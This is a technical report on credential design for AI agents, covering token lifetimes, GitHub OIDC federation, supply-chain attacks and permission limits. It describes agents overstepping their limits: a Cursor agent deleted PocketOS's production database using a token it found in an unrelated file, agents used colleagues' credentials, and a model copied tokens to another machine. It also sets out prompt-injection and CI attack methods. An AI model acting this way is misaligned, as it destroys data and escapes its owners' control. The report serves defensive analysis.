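Every token in these examples comes from a grant, the issuer's record of what the user approved. Refreshing a token doesn't renew the grant, and the two can expire at different times. An agent with five-minute access tokens could renew them 25,920 times in 90 days. If the grant has no end date, the agent effectively has standing access despite the short-lived tokens.

Refresh tokens have commonly been set to expire only when they are revoked or go unused for a set period. *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (Simons, 2017) announced that Microsoft's refresh tokens would expire after 90 days without use but otherwise last until revoked. Okta's current default is similar, with a limit of seven days without use. An agent that uses its refresh token every night never reaches either limit.

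Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's task ends on day 10, the employee who approved it leaves on day 30, and the agent reads customer data on day 45. Short access tokens alone wouldn't have stopped the agent, because each renewal would have succeeded. Kolhe works at Okta, which sells software to prevent this kind of access.

Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft from the IETF's OAuth group, would have issuers tell programs about both limits. In Watson's example, a user approves access for ten days and the issuer requires a renewal at least every seven:

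| When the program gets tokens | It must renew again within | The grant ends in |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 7 days | 10 days |
| Day 2 | 7 days | 8 days |
| Day 7 | 3 days | 3 days |

On day 7 the issuer gives the refresh token only three days, because the draft forbids any token from outlasting the grant. If the program had waited until day 8 to request its first renewal, the issuer would have refused the request, although the grant still had two days left.

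For the coding agent, the company could end the grant when the developer closes the ticket or after 40 hours, whichever comes first. The time limit covers tickets that people forget to close. It is ten hours longer than the estimate of 30 because the estimate may be wrong, and an agent cut off at hour 31 may leave the login service half converted. A broker can also check at each renewal that the developer still works at the company and still has access to the repository.

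General advice on token lifetimes may not suit agents that run for hours or days. Google Cloud's *Antipattern*, written for companies that use its Apigee software to run their own services, suggests access tokens that last about 30 minutes and refresh tokens that last 24 hours. A 30-hour job would lose access about six hours before it finished, unless renewals also extended the refresh token.

Some permissions should expire sooner than others. Watson suggests using separate refresh tokens, such as a short-lived one for financial data and a longer-lived one for basic user details. The user then has to approve more requests, and the program has to manage more tokens.

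### Asking a user who is away

If the grant will end before the job does, the agent's software can warn the user. Watson also suggests a page where users can extend a grant themselves. The software would then receive the new end date at its next renewal, without a new login.

Users can approve an agent's individual actions on their phones through a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent's software sends the issuer a request that identifies the user, then waits while the issuer contacts the user's phone. The software receives a token only if the user approves in time. Okta offers this through Auth0 for actions that an agent takes while the user is doing something else.

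Waiting for approval can delay the agent by hours. Suppose the company requires the developer's approval every four hours, and the developer answers at once between 08:00 and 23:00 and sleeps the rest of the time. The agent starts at 18:00 and gets approval at 22:00. At 02:00 it stops and waits six hours for the next approval. It then works until midnight, with approvals every four hours, and waits another eight hours. It finishes at 14:00 on the third day, 14 hours late, after seven approvals.

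Before going to bed, the developer could approve access until 08:00 to avoid the first delay, but the agent would then work all night without anyone checking on it. A colleague on the night shift could approve access to company resources, such as a repository, but shouldn't be able to approve access to the developer's own mail.

Asking for approval only before risky steps causes fewer interruptions than asking at fixed times. The coding agent could renew its access to its own branch automatically until the grant ends, and ask before it changes the live database. If the developer is asleep, the agent can write tests while it waits. The request should name the exact change, because a general request to continue gives the developer little information for deciding.

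## Build-job tokens and federation as a pattern for coding agents

A build job is an automated run that tests or publishes code. It starts on an event, such as a developer saving a change, and often finishes within minutes. It runs unattended and needs credentials every time. It also runs code written by many strangers, because most programs depend on third-party libraries. A coding agent that picks up a ticket, installs those libraries and runs the tests is in much the same position. Build jobs have used short-lived credentials for years, and attackers have had time to find ways around them.

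GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running build jobs. A team describes its jobs in a workflow, a file in the repository that lists what starts each job and which steps it takes. Colleagues can review changes to this file like any other code.

### The token GitHub creates for each job

Before each job starts, GitHub creates an installation token for it, named GITHUB_TOKEN, which works only in the repository containing the workflow. According to GitHub, the token expires when the job finishes. Jobs on GitHub's own machines can run for at most six hours, so their tokens can't last longer than that. Jobs on a company's own machines can run for up to five days, but GitHub renews their tokens for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, GitHub suggests a personal access token or some other method, which can mean going back to a long-lived credential.

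The token's default permissions depend partly on the age of the company's GitHub organisation. The default used to be read and write access, which GitHub (2023) decided was too permissive. It made read-only the default for new organisations but did not change existing ones. A new organisation inside an enterprise, GitHub's grouping for large customers, inherits the enterprise's setting, so it may still start with write access.

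A workflow can also set its own permissions, for all its jobs or for one:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  pull-requests: write
```

A job with these lines can read the code and comment on a pull request, but it can't change the code. The token gets no access to anything missing from the list (GitHub, 2021). *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined Java, Python and C++ repositories and found widespread gaps in how workflows set permissions.

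### Federation with a cloud provider

The job token doesn't work at AWS, so a job that uploads a finished program there needs a second credential. Teams have often stored an AWS access key in GitHub as a "secret" that their jobs can read. GitHub (2026) acknowledges that such secrets are hard to use safely, because it can restrict them only to a repository or an organisation.

OIDC federation removes the stored key. In this arrangement, a service accepts a signed identity statement from another platform and returns a short-lived credential. (OIDC is short for OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth.) With GitHub and AWS it works like this:

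1. An administrator tells AWS to accept statements signed by GitHub, and writes a trust rule that specifies which jobs may use a certain role.
2. The team adds the permission "id-token: write" to the workflow. Despite the name, this permission doesn't let the job change anything. It only lets the job request a statement about itself.
3. When the job needs AWS, it requests the statement. GitHub returns a signed JWT that expires in less than five minutes.
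4. The job sends the JWT to AWS with the name of the role.
5. AWS checks the signature against GitHub's public keys and compares the statement with the trust rule.
6. If they match, AWS returns a temporary credential for the role.

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the fields in the statement. These are some of them, as they might look for a job that publishes the login service:

| Field | What it records | Example |
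|---|---|---|
| aud | The service that should accept the statement | sts.amazonaws.com |
| sub | The subject, a summary of where the job came from | repo:example-co/login-service:ref:refs/heads/main |
| event_name | What started the job | push |
| actor | Whose account started it | A developer's username |
| workflow_sha | The exact version of the workflow file | A long identifier |

Unlike GitHub's own token, the AWS credential can outlast the job. If a job takes three minutes and its AWS session lasts an hour, malicious code that copies the credential can use it for most of that hour. Setting the session to 15 minutes shortens the time the stolen credential works.

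### A correct trust rule and a faulty one

This condition admits only jobs that run on the main branch of one repository:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-co/login-service:ref:refs/heads/main",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

This one admits jobs from every repository on GitHub:

```json
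"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

The second rule doesn't keep out strangers' jobs, because any GitHub job can request a statement meant for AWS. Checking the signature doesn't keep them out either, because GitHub signs all its customers' statements with the same keys. Someone who knows the role's name could create a free GitHub account, run a job there and receive the company's AWS credentials.

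*No keys attached* (2023), from the monitoring software company Datadog, describes a search for this mistake. Datadog's researchers collected the names of more than 500 roles, in over 275 AWS accounts, from public workflow files, then tried to assume each role from a job of their own. "A number" of attempts succeeded, but the researchers don't say how many. Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* reports finding dozens of public repositories with similar faults at AWS or Google Cloud in the same year.

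One of Datadog's successes was a role belonging to the UK's Government Digital Service. The agency's engineers had written both checks, but in two blocks with the same name. Terraform, the tool that turned their file into AWS settings, kept only the second block, which checked the audience. The role could read and change every repository in the account's AWS code-storage service, including copies of private ones. The agency corrected the rule within 26 hours and found no sign in its logs that anyone had exploited it. Since June 2025, AWS has refused to create new roles with this fault, though older ones remain.

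A rule can also be too loose within the right repository. A guide from GitHub includes a rule that, adapted to this example, ends in "login-service:*" and admits every branch, pull request and environment. (An environment is a named group of settings, such as "production", that a job can refer to.) The wildcard is tempting because the subject's format changes. If a job names an environment, the subject contains that name instead of the branch. Classmethod, a consultancy, points out that a rule based only on the subject therefore can't require both a particular branch and a particular environment. A company that lets an agent push branches shouldn't use this wildcard in the rule for a powerful role, because a workflow on any of those branches could use the role.

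### Repository names that a stranger can take over

Even the correct rule had a weakness until 2026, because it identified the repository only by name. Suppose a company deletes its GitHub organisation but forgets to remove the AWS role that trusted it. A stranger can later register the organisation's name, create a repository under its old name and run a job whose subject matches the rule.

*Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) measured how often companies leave themselves open to this. Skverer works at Astrix, which sells software for managing machine credentials and could inspect its customers' cloud settings. Of the GitHub owner names that customers' AWS roles trusted, 14% were free for anyone to register, compared with 24% in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. These are shares of names, not roles. On average, more than 12 cloud identities trusted each abandoned name.

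An attacker also needs the role's name. Skverer searched public code and found about 28,000 workflows that request identity statements, around 10,000 of which verifiably used them to log in to a major cloud provider. The full details of the cloud identity were printed in 22% of workflows for AWS and 29% for Google Cloud, but only 1% for Azure, where developers nearly always keep the details in a separate setting. Skverer estimates that about eight exposed identities become available to strangers each month, assuming abandoned projects print these details as often as active ones.

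GitHub now adds permanent ID numbers to the subject for repositories created after 15 July 2026. The subject in the example would become "repo:example-co@123456/login-service@456789:ref:refs/heads/main". Older repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in. If a stranger re-creates a deleted repository today, its subject will have the new format and won't match an exact rule written in the old one. Anyone who took over a name before the cutoff could still have a matching subject.

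### Publishing packages without a stored token

Package registries have adopted the same method and call it "trusted publishing". A maintainer used to store a long-lived npm token in GitHub so that a release job could upload new versions. With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish the package. The release job sends npm a signed statement from GitHub, and npm accepts the upload if the statement matches that repository and workflow.

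PyPI introduced this in 2023 and npm in 2025. GitHub, which owns npm, announced tighter security for the registry after a series of attacks (Johnivan, 2025, *How GitHub Is Securing the Software Supply Chain*). By the end of 2025, npm had revoked its "classic" tokens, which never expired, and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days.

According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), both registries check the organisation, the repository, the workflow's filename and, if the maintainer chose one, the environment. They don't check the branch. A maintainer who wants to restrict publishing to the main branch has to require an environment, then set a rule on GitHub that only jobs on that branch may use it.

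In spring 2026 attackers published malware through trusted publishing in two attacks, one by running code inside a genuine release job and the other by writing their own release job.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in about six minutes. TanStack's own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, gives the sequence:

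1. The attacker made a copy of TanStack's repository, added malicious code under a false "claude" identity and opened a pull request.
2. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built the proposed code to measure its size. It used a type of trigger that skips the approval GitHub normally requires for a newcomer's first pull request.
3. The malicious code altered files that the job then saved in a cache, a store of downloaded libraries that later jobs reuse. The workflow's author had given the job read-only permissions, but those permissions don't govern the cache.
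4. The attacker removed the changes from the pull request and closed it. The altered cache stayed.
5. Nearly eight hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the real release job. The job loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code.
6. The code searched the memory of the program running the job, took the identity token and used it to upload packages to npm.

The release job's own publishing step never ran, because the malicious code had broken the tests. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms that the attacker didn't modify the release workflow. TanStack found no evidence that anyone had stolen an npm token.

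As with malware on an agent's own machine, the token's short lifetime didn't stop the attack, because the attacker's code was already there when GitHub issued the token. Creating the credential only when a job needs it didn't help either, since the code could wait until then.

An outside researcher reported the attack within about half an hour. TanStack considers this partly luck, because a more careful attacker wouldn't have broken the tests and might have gone unnoticed for hours. Installing an affected version ran a program that collected credentials, including those for AWS, GitHub and Vault. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the victims, but Mandiant investigators found no evidence of tampering in the code Grafana delivers to users.

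### The Red Hat attack

Three weeks later an attacker published malicious versions of packages from Red Hat. Unit 42 counts at least 32 packages with about 80,000 downloads a week, and traces the attack to an employee's compromised GitHub account. How the attacker got into the account is unconfirmed.

Red Hat required a review for changes to its main branch, but the attacker had a stolen account that could create new branches. The attacker put a fake release workflow on a new branch, using the same filename as the real workflow. GitHub ran it immediately and signed a truthful statement about where it came from, and npm accepted the packages because the filename matched. BoostSecurity recovered nine of these branches, each of which existed for between one and 73 seconds.

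BoostSecurity infers from this that Red Hat hadn't required an environment, though it couldn't see Red Hat's npm settings. Each package also came with a signed public record of its origin, which named the temporary branch, but the publishing process didn't check whether Red Hat releases from that branch.

Later that day the attacker began adding files to other branches in the same repositories. One of these files configured Claude Code to run a malicious script at the start of any session on that branch. Removing the bad packages from npm did not remove these files. A coding agent that opened an affected branch would run the script before reading its ticket, and the script could then steal any credentials the agent's process could access.

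### How federation changes an attack

Federation removed the credential that a thief could copy and use later from another computer. TanStack's attacker needed a release job to run each time, and the team could shut the attacker out by clearing the cache and correcting the workflow. The Red Hat attacker had to create a new branch for every batch of packages, which left a trace each time. In the Trivy case, by contrast, the attackers seem to have come back weeks later with credentials that still worked.

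But federation doesn't verify that the code making a request is the code the team meant to run. It also moves some of the risk to GitHub accounts. Adnan Khan, a security researcher quoted by BoostSecurity, says that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token", meaning that thieves now steal GitHub personal access tokens instead. Adventures in Nodeland, a JavaScript blog, makes a similar argument about an attack on Axios, a popular library whose maintainer lost control of a logged-in session. It argues that trusted publishing would have certified the malicious release as the maintainer's own.

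Khan's comparison goes a little too far, because a company can put more obstacles between a GitHub account and a release than it could between an npm token and one. GitHub added several in the months around these attacks, including "staged" publishing at npm, which holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. The following table gives a judgement of how four such measures would have affected the two attacks:

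| Measure | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing only from the main branch | No effect: the release job was already running there | Would have blocked the temporary branches |
| Staged publishing | Would have held the packages for approval | Would have held the packages for approval |
| A cache that untrusted jobs can't change | Would have blocked this route | No effect: the attacker didn't use the cache |
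| Identity permission only in a separate publishing job | Would have helped if that job didn't load the cache | No effect: the attacker wrote the workflow |

Staged publishing helps in both cases, but it's optional and again requires a person to be available. In its account, TanStack criticizes trusted publishing for having no review of each release, and considers going back to short-lived tokens that someone approves by hand.

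### Running a coding agent in a build job

A company can run a coding agent as a step in a build job, which gives the agent the job's credentials. For the slow login page, the job could start when someone files an issue on GitHub. The agent gets a token that covers one repository and expires when the job ends. The 30-hour database migration wouldn't fit, because a job on GitHub's machines stops after six hours. A job on the company's own machines could run longer, but its token would expire after 24 hours.

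As with any installation token, the company needs GitHub's branch rules to stop an agent that can write code from changing the main branch. At AWS, the trust rule can distinguish between branches. For example, the company could let jobs on branches whose names start with "agent/" use a role that can only read login logs, and let jobs on the main branch use the role that can upload finished programs.

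This works only if the job runs on the agent's branch. When a new issue triggers a job, GitHub runs it on the main branch, since an issue has no branch. The agent's identity statement would then have the same subject as the real release job's, and the correct trust rule shown earlier would admit both. Anyone who can file an issue might be able to steer an agent with access to the upload role. The company can prevent this by leaving "id-token: write" out of the agent's job, or by requiring an environment that this job can't use.

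GitHub also prevents code pushed with the job token from starting other workflows. This restriction is meant to prevent endless loops, but it also means that a hijacked agent can't simply push a false release workflow and have it run, as the Red Hat attacker did. However, the agent's push doesn't start the team's tests either. A team that gets around this by giving the agent a personal access token loses the protection and leaves the agent with a credential that outlasts the job.

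### A task that nobody reviewed in advance

The pattern suits build jobs because a reviewed file lists their steps. If the steps are to run the tests and upload one program, the team can work out which permissions the job needs. The signed statement records the exact version of the file, so a cloud provider that supports such checks can confirm that the job started from approved instructions.

For an agent, the file might contain only an instruction to start the agent and give it the ticket. The statement would be identical whether the agent was fixing the login page or following instructions that an attacker had hidden in the ticket. Agents also do things they weren't asked to do when no attacker is involved. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, one of which measured harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%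 under realistic prompting. None of the access-control work in the review addresses such unrequested actions.

The two differ less than they seem to, because TanStack's release job also ran code that wasn't in its reviewed file. That suggests treating the agent like a stranger's pull request and splitting the work into two jobs. The agent runs in the first job, which can read the repository but has no access to identity statements, and saves its changes as a file. The second job has no agent and follows fixed steps to put the changes on a new branch and open a pull request. It must not run the changed code or load a cache that the agent could have altered. A person still has to read the changes before merging them, because the next release job will run that code with permission to publish.

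## What a hijacked or misbehaving agent can do before its credential expires

Keeping a coding agent away from publishing rights matters because credential expiry does little when the agent itself causes the harm. A hijacked agent already holds its token, runs on the expected machine and can sign with the right private key, so it passes the checks that stop a thief with a copied token. An agent that misbehaves without being hijacked can do the same damage.

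### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 it had a coding agent working in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account:

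1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
2. It needed a Railway token for that, so it went looking and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it permitted everything else too.
3. The agent sent Railway one request to delete the volume. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
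4. The volume held the live production database, and its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane published this account while the data still seemed lost, but Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Farrant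 (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, puts the outage at more than 30 hours, so PocketOS spent most of that time waiting to learn whether the data could be recovered.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of the cause, but Crane confirms that the instructions from Cursor and PocketOS did contain such rules, and calls them "advisory, not enforcing". *Agent Authenticator*, which reviews five incidents, also finds that a safeguard running inside the agent can fail along with the agent.

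Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict a token. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make these options obvious. Both may be partly right, because those limits restrict which systems a token can reach, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention a token that permits only one kind of operation, such as changing domains. A token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database.

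### What would have prevented it

If the token in the file had lasted an hour, it would probably have expired long before the agent found it, and Railway would have refused the request. But if Crane had happened to change a domain a few minutes earlier, the file would have held a fresh token with the same permissions, and nine seconds is shorter than any token lifetime in practical use.

A token that permitted only domain changes would have prevented the deletion, however old the token was. The agent could still have broken the company's web addresses, but Crane could probably have fixed them in an afternoon.

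With just-in-time issuance, the file would not have contained a token. But the agent was already stuck on a credential problem and might well have asked the broker for a new one. If the broker gave full access to every agent it recognised, it would have issued a properly logged token, and the agent could have used that to delete the same volume.

Agents rarely take credentials that aren't theirs, but they do it often enough to matter. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three models continue 100 real coding sessions each. The agent's own credential stopped working, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. Some agents never found the file, so the rate among those that did was higher. Lim and Neo also cite a case OpenAI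 reported in which a model copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job. The user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

There are many such credentials to find. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools. In that analysis, 53% of the servers relied on API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

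### Instructions hidden in text

An attacker can deliberately cause this kind of damage by using prompt injection against an agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this works because the agent's software puts a fetched web page or email into the same context as the user's request, and the model may treat the attacker's instructions as part of that request.

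Suppose a shop has an agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. Anyone can send the agent text by emailing the shop. If an email tells the agent to refund twenty other orders and the agent complies, the payment service receives twenty valid requests from an agent allowed to make refunds.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a failure of authorization. They ask how to block a stranger's text, but also what authority that text can cause the agent to use and whether anything limits it. Filters that look for hidden instructions miss some attacks. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who supply false data instead, such as a wrong value for a payment. If an invoice carries the attacker's account number, an agent asked to pay it can send the attacker money without following any hidden instruction.

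### Broad and narrow tokens under attack

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much harm hijacked agents do under different permission limits. The experiment used 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each one, the agent fetched some content that contained an attacker's instruction, and then made its next request. Hagverdiyev saved that request and sent exactly the same one to the service four times, with a different arrangement each time:

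- a broad bearer token, with an expiry time but no limits on actions or resources
- a token limited to the actions and resources the task needed
- a token with those limits that also required proof of a private key, using DPoP
- the same limits, checked by a separate policy program

Because the request was identical each time, any difference in the result came from the permissions and not from the model happening to choose differently. Five small models each attempted every task ten times. With the broad token, the service carried out a harmful request in this share of the valid attempts:

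| Model | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% |

That comes to 1,649 harmful actions. There were none under any of the three limited arrangements. The models were just as badly hijacked, since they made the same requests, but the service refused them. It didn't refuse any request that the task permitted.

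Adding proof of a private key made no difference, because the hijacked agent had the key. The expiry time on the broad token didn't prevent any of the 1,649 actions either.

Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correct permission check should produce zero. Choosing the right limits is harder, and in this test the researcher had written them in advance for each task. The models were also far smaller than those most companies use for agents, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a leading model would obey the hidden text. In a second test on six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with narrow ones. The agent completed the user's task in only five or six of the 24, so little can be learned from many of the runs.

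In an early pilot, an agent that was allowed to make a certain payment made it twice, and the service accepted both because each payment on its own was within the token's scope.

### Three thousand calls in five minutes

The number of calls an agent can make is its call rate multiplied by the time it has. An agent that makes ten calls a second with a five-minute token can make

10 × 300 = 3,000 calls

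and with a one-hour token it can make 36,000. How much harm those calls do depends on what each one permits:

| What one call can do | Harm with a five-minute token | Harm with a one-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a whole database | The database, on the first call | The same |
| Delete one of 2,000 files | All 2,000 files, within 200 seconds | The same |
| Read one of 50,000 customer records | 3,000 records | 36,000 records |
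| Refund up to $50 | $150,000 | $1.8 million |

The shorter lifetime makes no difference in the first two rows. In the last two, it cuts the harm by a factor of twelve, but only if the agent can't get another token. With a five-minute token, slowing the agent to one call a second would cut the figures in the last two rows by a factor of ten and leave 1,700 of the 2,000 files in place.

The totals also grow with the number of agents. Fifty hijacked copies of the refund agent could make 150,000 calls in five minutes. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

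The final factor is whether anyone can undo the action. PocketOS lost a weekend but got its data back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to the production server reportedly erased a finished season, months of work, and the show can't air. Backups can protect against deletion, but if an agent sends the 3,000 customer records in the table to a stranger, nobody can get them back.

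### Asking the broker for more

A hijacked agent that can request new credentials can keep working after its five-minute token expires. If it gets a new token from the broker every five minutes, it can make 3,000 calls with each one until somebody stops it. Its requests to the broker look normal because they come from a known agent and ask for access that the agent is allowed to have.

The agent can also request access to a different resource each time. Suppose the policy lets a coding agent read any of 40 repositories, one per token. Every token is narrow and short-lived, but after 40 requests the agent has read all 40 repositories. The broker can prevent this by limiting the number of repositories per task, for example by allowing three and requiring a person's approval for a fourth.

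The broker can also help an attacker by explaining why it refused each request, because a hijacked agent can keep adjusting its requests until one succeeds. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore recommend giving every refused request the same reply. But then an honest agent that has made a small mistake can't tell what to correct, and may give up or look for a credential elsewhere.

A single-use token doesn't stop an agent from repeating an action if the agent can get another token. Suppose a manager approves one $40 refund, the connection drops, and the agent starts a new session and asks again. A poorly designed broker would issue a second token for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes CapLease, a system that stores each approval in a permanent record, along with the exact action and the number of times the agent may perform it. A retry or a new session leads back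 to the same record, so it can't create a second refund. CapLease relies on an earlier check to decide whether the refund should be approved.

Restarting an agent from a saved state creates a similar risk. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a restored agent often repeats its requests in slightly different words, so the service treats them as new and may repeat a payment it has already made. The survey found almost no research on retiring a token when the authority behind it ends, tracing which credential permitted which action, or undoing the results.

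### Checking every action

A company can check each action before it happens, including details such as a refund's amount and recipient, instead of trusting the agent for five minutes at a time.

The permitted values must come from a source the attacker can't change. *RATION* (2026) takes them from the user's original request. If a manager writes "refund order 1182, at most $40", a model turns that into a permitted order number and a maximum amount. The model can also record a limit on the number of calls or total spending if the request states one. The model is told not to invent restrictions, so a vague request such as "deal with today's refunds" produces no limits. The company needs default limits for those cases.

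Checking each action adds delay. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, a typical request took about 2 milliseconds with the broad token and 14 to 24 milliseconds with the separate policy program. Both were measured on one machine, and a real network would add more. The delay hardly matters for an agent that takes several seconds between calls.

### Limits on number and value

A limit on the total stops a long series of individually acceptable actions. If the refund agent may pay out $50 at a time and $1,000 a day, a hijacker can reach the daily limit with 20 refunds in two seconds. The shop then loses $1,000 instead of $150,000, however long the token lasts. Honest customers get no automatic refunds for the rest of the day, but that is a much smaller problem.

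*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to share trading. An agent's permission to place orders can specify which shares it may trade, the largest order it may place, the most it may lose in a day and the number of orders it may place in a given period. The service must refuse any order outside those limits, even if the trading account could handle it.

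A service can easily miscount an agent's total spending when several requests arrive at once. Suppose the refund agent has spent $950 of its $1,000 limit and sends two $50 refunds at the same moment. If the service checks both before recording either, each appears to be within the limit, and the total reaches $1,050. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, avoids this by also counting money reserved for payments in progress.

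*AESP* approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so a company that adds a generous policy for emergencies also weakens its strict everyday policy. But the design requires a person to authorize any change that gives an agent more freedom.

Sub-agents can also multiply an allowance. If a main agent may make 100 calls and gives each of ten sub-agents a copy of that allowance, the group can make 1,100. *Concordat* (2026), a programming toolkit for agents, subtracts each sub-agent's share from the main agent's allowance, so the total stays at 100. An earlier version accepted negative shares, which let an agent increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative one. This small accounting mistake effectively removed the limit, and the developers have since fixed it.

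These limits do little against a single harmful action. One call was enough to cause harm at PocketOS, and one email can give away a password.

### Approval and delay

A company can require a person's approval for irreversible actions. *Concordat* lets the model request approval, but only the application's approval function can grant it. Crane wants hosting companies to enforce the same separation with a text message or email confirmation that an agent can't complete. Asking the caller to type "DELETE" wouldn't be enough, since an agent can type it too.

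Approval works best for rare actions. Deleting a production database happens perhaps once a year, so a request to approve it should get someone's attention. Requests to approve every refund would be too frequent to get the same attention.

A delay doesn't require anyone to be available at the time. Before the PocketOS incident, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that both now have the 48-hour delay, and gave the incident as the reason. With that delay, the deletion would still have caused an outage, but PocketOS could have ended it without waiting for Railway.

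Forty-eight hours can still be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 17:00 on Sunday, before an office that closes for the weekend reopens. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company might not notice a missing archive that it opens once a month. The delay also has to apply to the agent's own token, or a hijacked agent could delete the volume and then cancel the waiting period.

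### Alerts on unusual requests

Alerts make a delay more useful, because someone has to know about the deletion in time to reverse it. At PocketOS there was a clear warning sign: a token that Crane had created for changing domains was used to delete a database. But Abdelwahab writes that Railway treated the request like any other from a script or a build job. Emailing the owner about each scheduled deletion would take little effort and would give them most of the 48 hours to respond.

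When harm builds up over many calls, the alert has to stop the agent automatically. If software suspends the refund agent after 30 seconds of unusual activity, the agent will have made 300 calls instead of 3,000. The software has to block new credentials as well as the current one, for the reasons given earlier.

It is difficult to decide what counts as unusual because an agent's normal work changes with every task. It is harder if the agent uses a developer's own token, because the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's and so can't apply a stricter standard to the agent. *Agent Authenticator* lists this among the failures it found.

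A patient attacker can also stay below the threshold. A hijacked agent that reads one extra customer record a minute, eight hours a day, reads 2,400 in a five-day week. With five-minute tokens, it renews its access about 480 times in that period, and each renewal looks routine.

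## What frequent renewal costs

Even an agent that is working properly must renew its tokens frequently, and any renewal can fail. Web certificates provide the best record of what happens as lifetimes shrink, because their maximum lifetime is falling on a published schedule and companies often explain publicly why one of theirs expired.

A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain name, such as example.com. An issuer signs it after the site's owner proves that they control the domain. When a browser connects, the server presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. If the certificate has expired, the browser shows a warning page, and other software usually refuses to connect.

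### From 398 days to 47

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime. In April 2025 it voted to cut this in three steps, which *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

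According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers voted for the change, five abstained and none voted against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it.

The ballot's main argument is that a certificate is accurate on the day of issue and becomes less reliable afterwards. For example, a domain may change hands while its previous owner still holds a valid certificate for it. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) studied 675,000 certificates that had outlasted the registration of their domain names. Most stayed valid for nearly 90 more days, and hardly anyone revoked them. The study ran for only six months, so it mostly caught certificates with short lifetimes. One-year certificates presumably stay valid for longer after the registration ends.

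The ballot also argues that revocation is a poor substitute for expiry. A browser can check an expiry date by itself, but to check for revocation it needs information from outside the site, and that information may be late, incomplete or unavailable.

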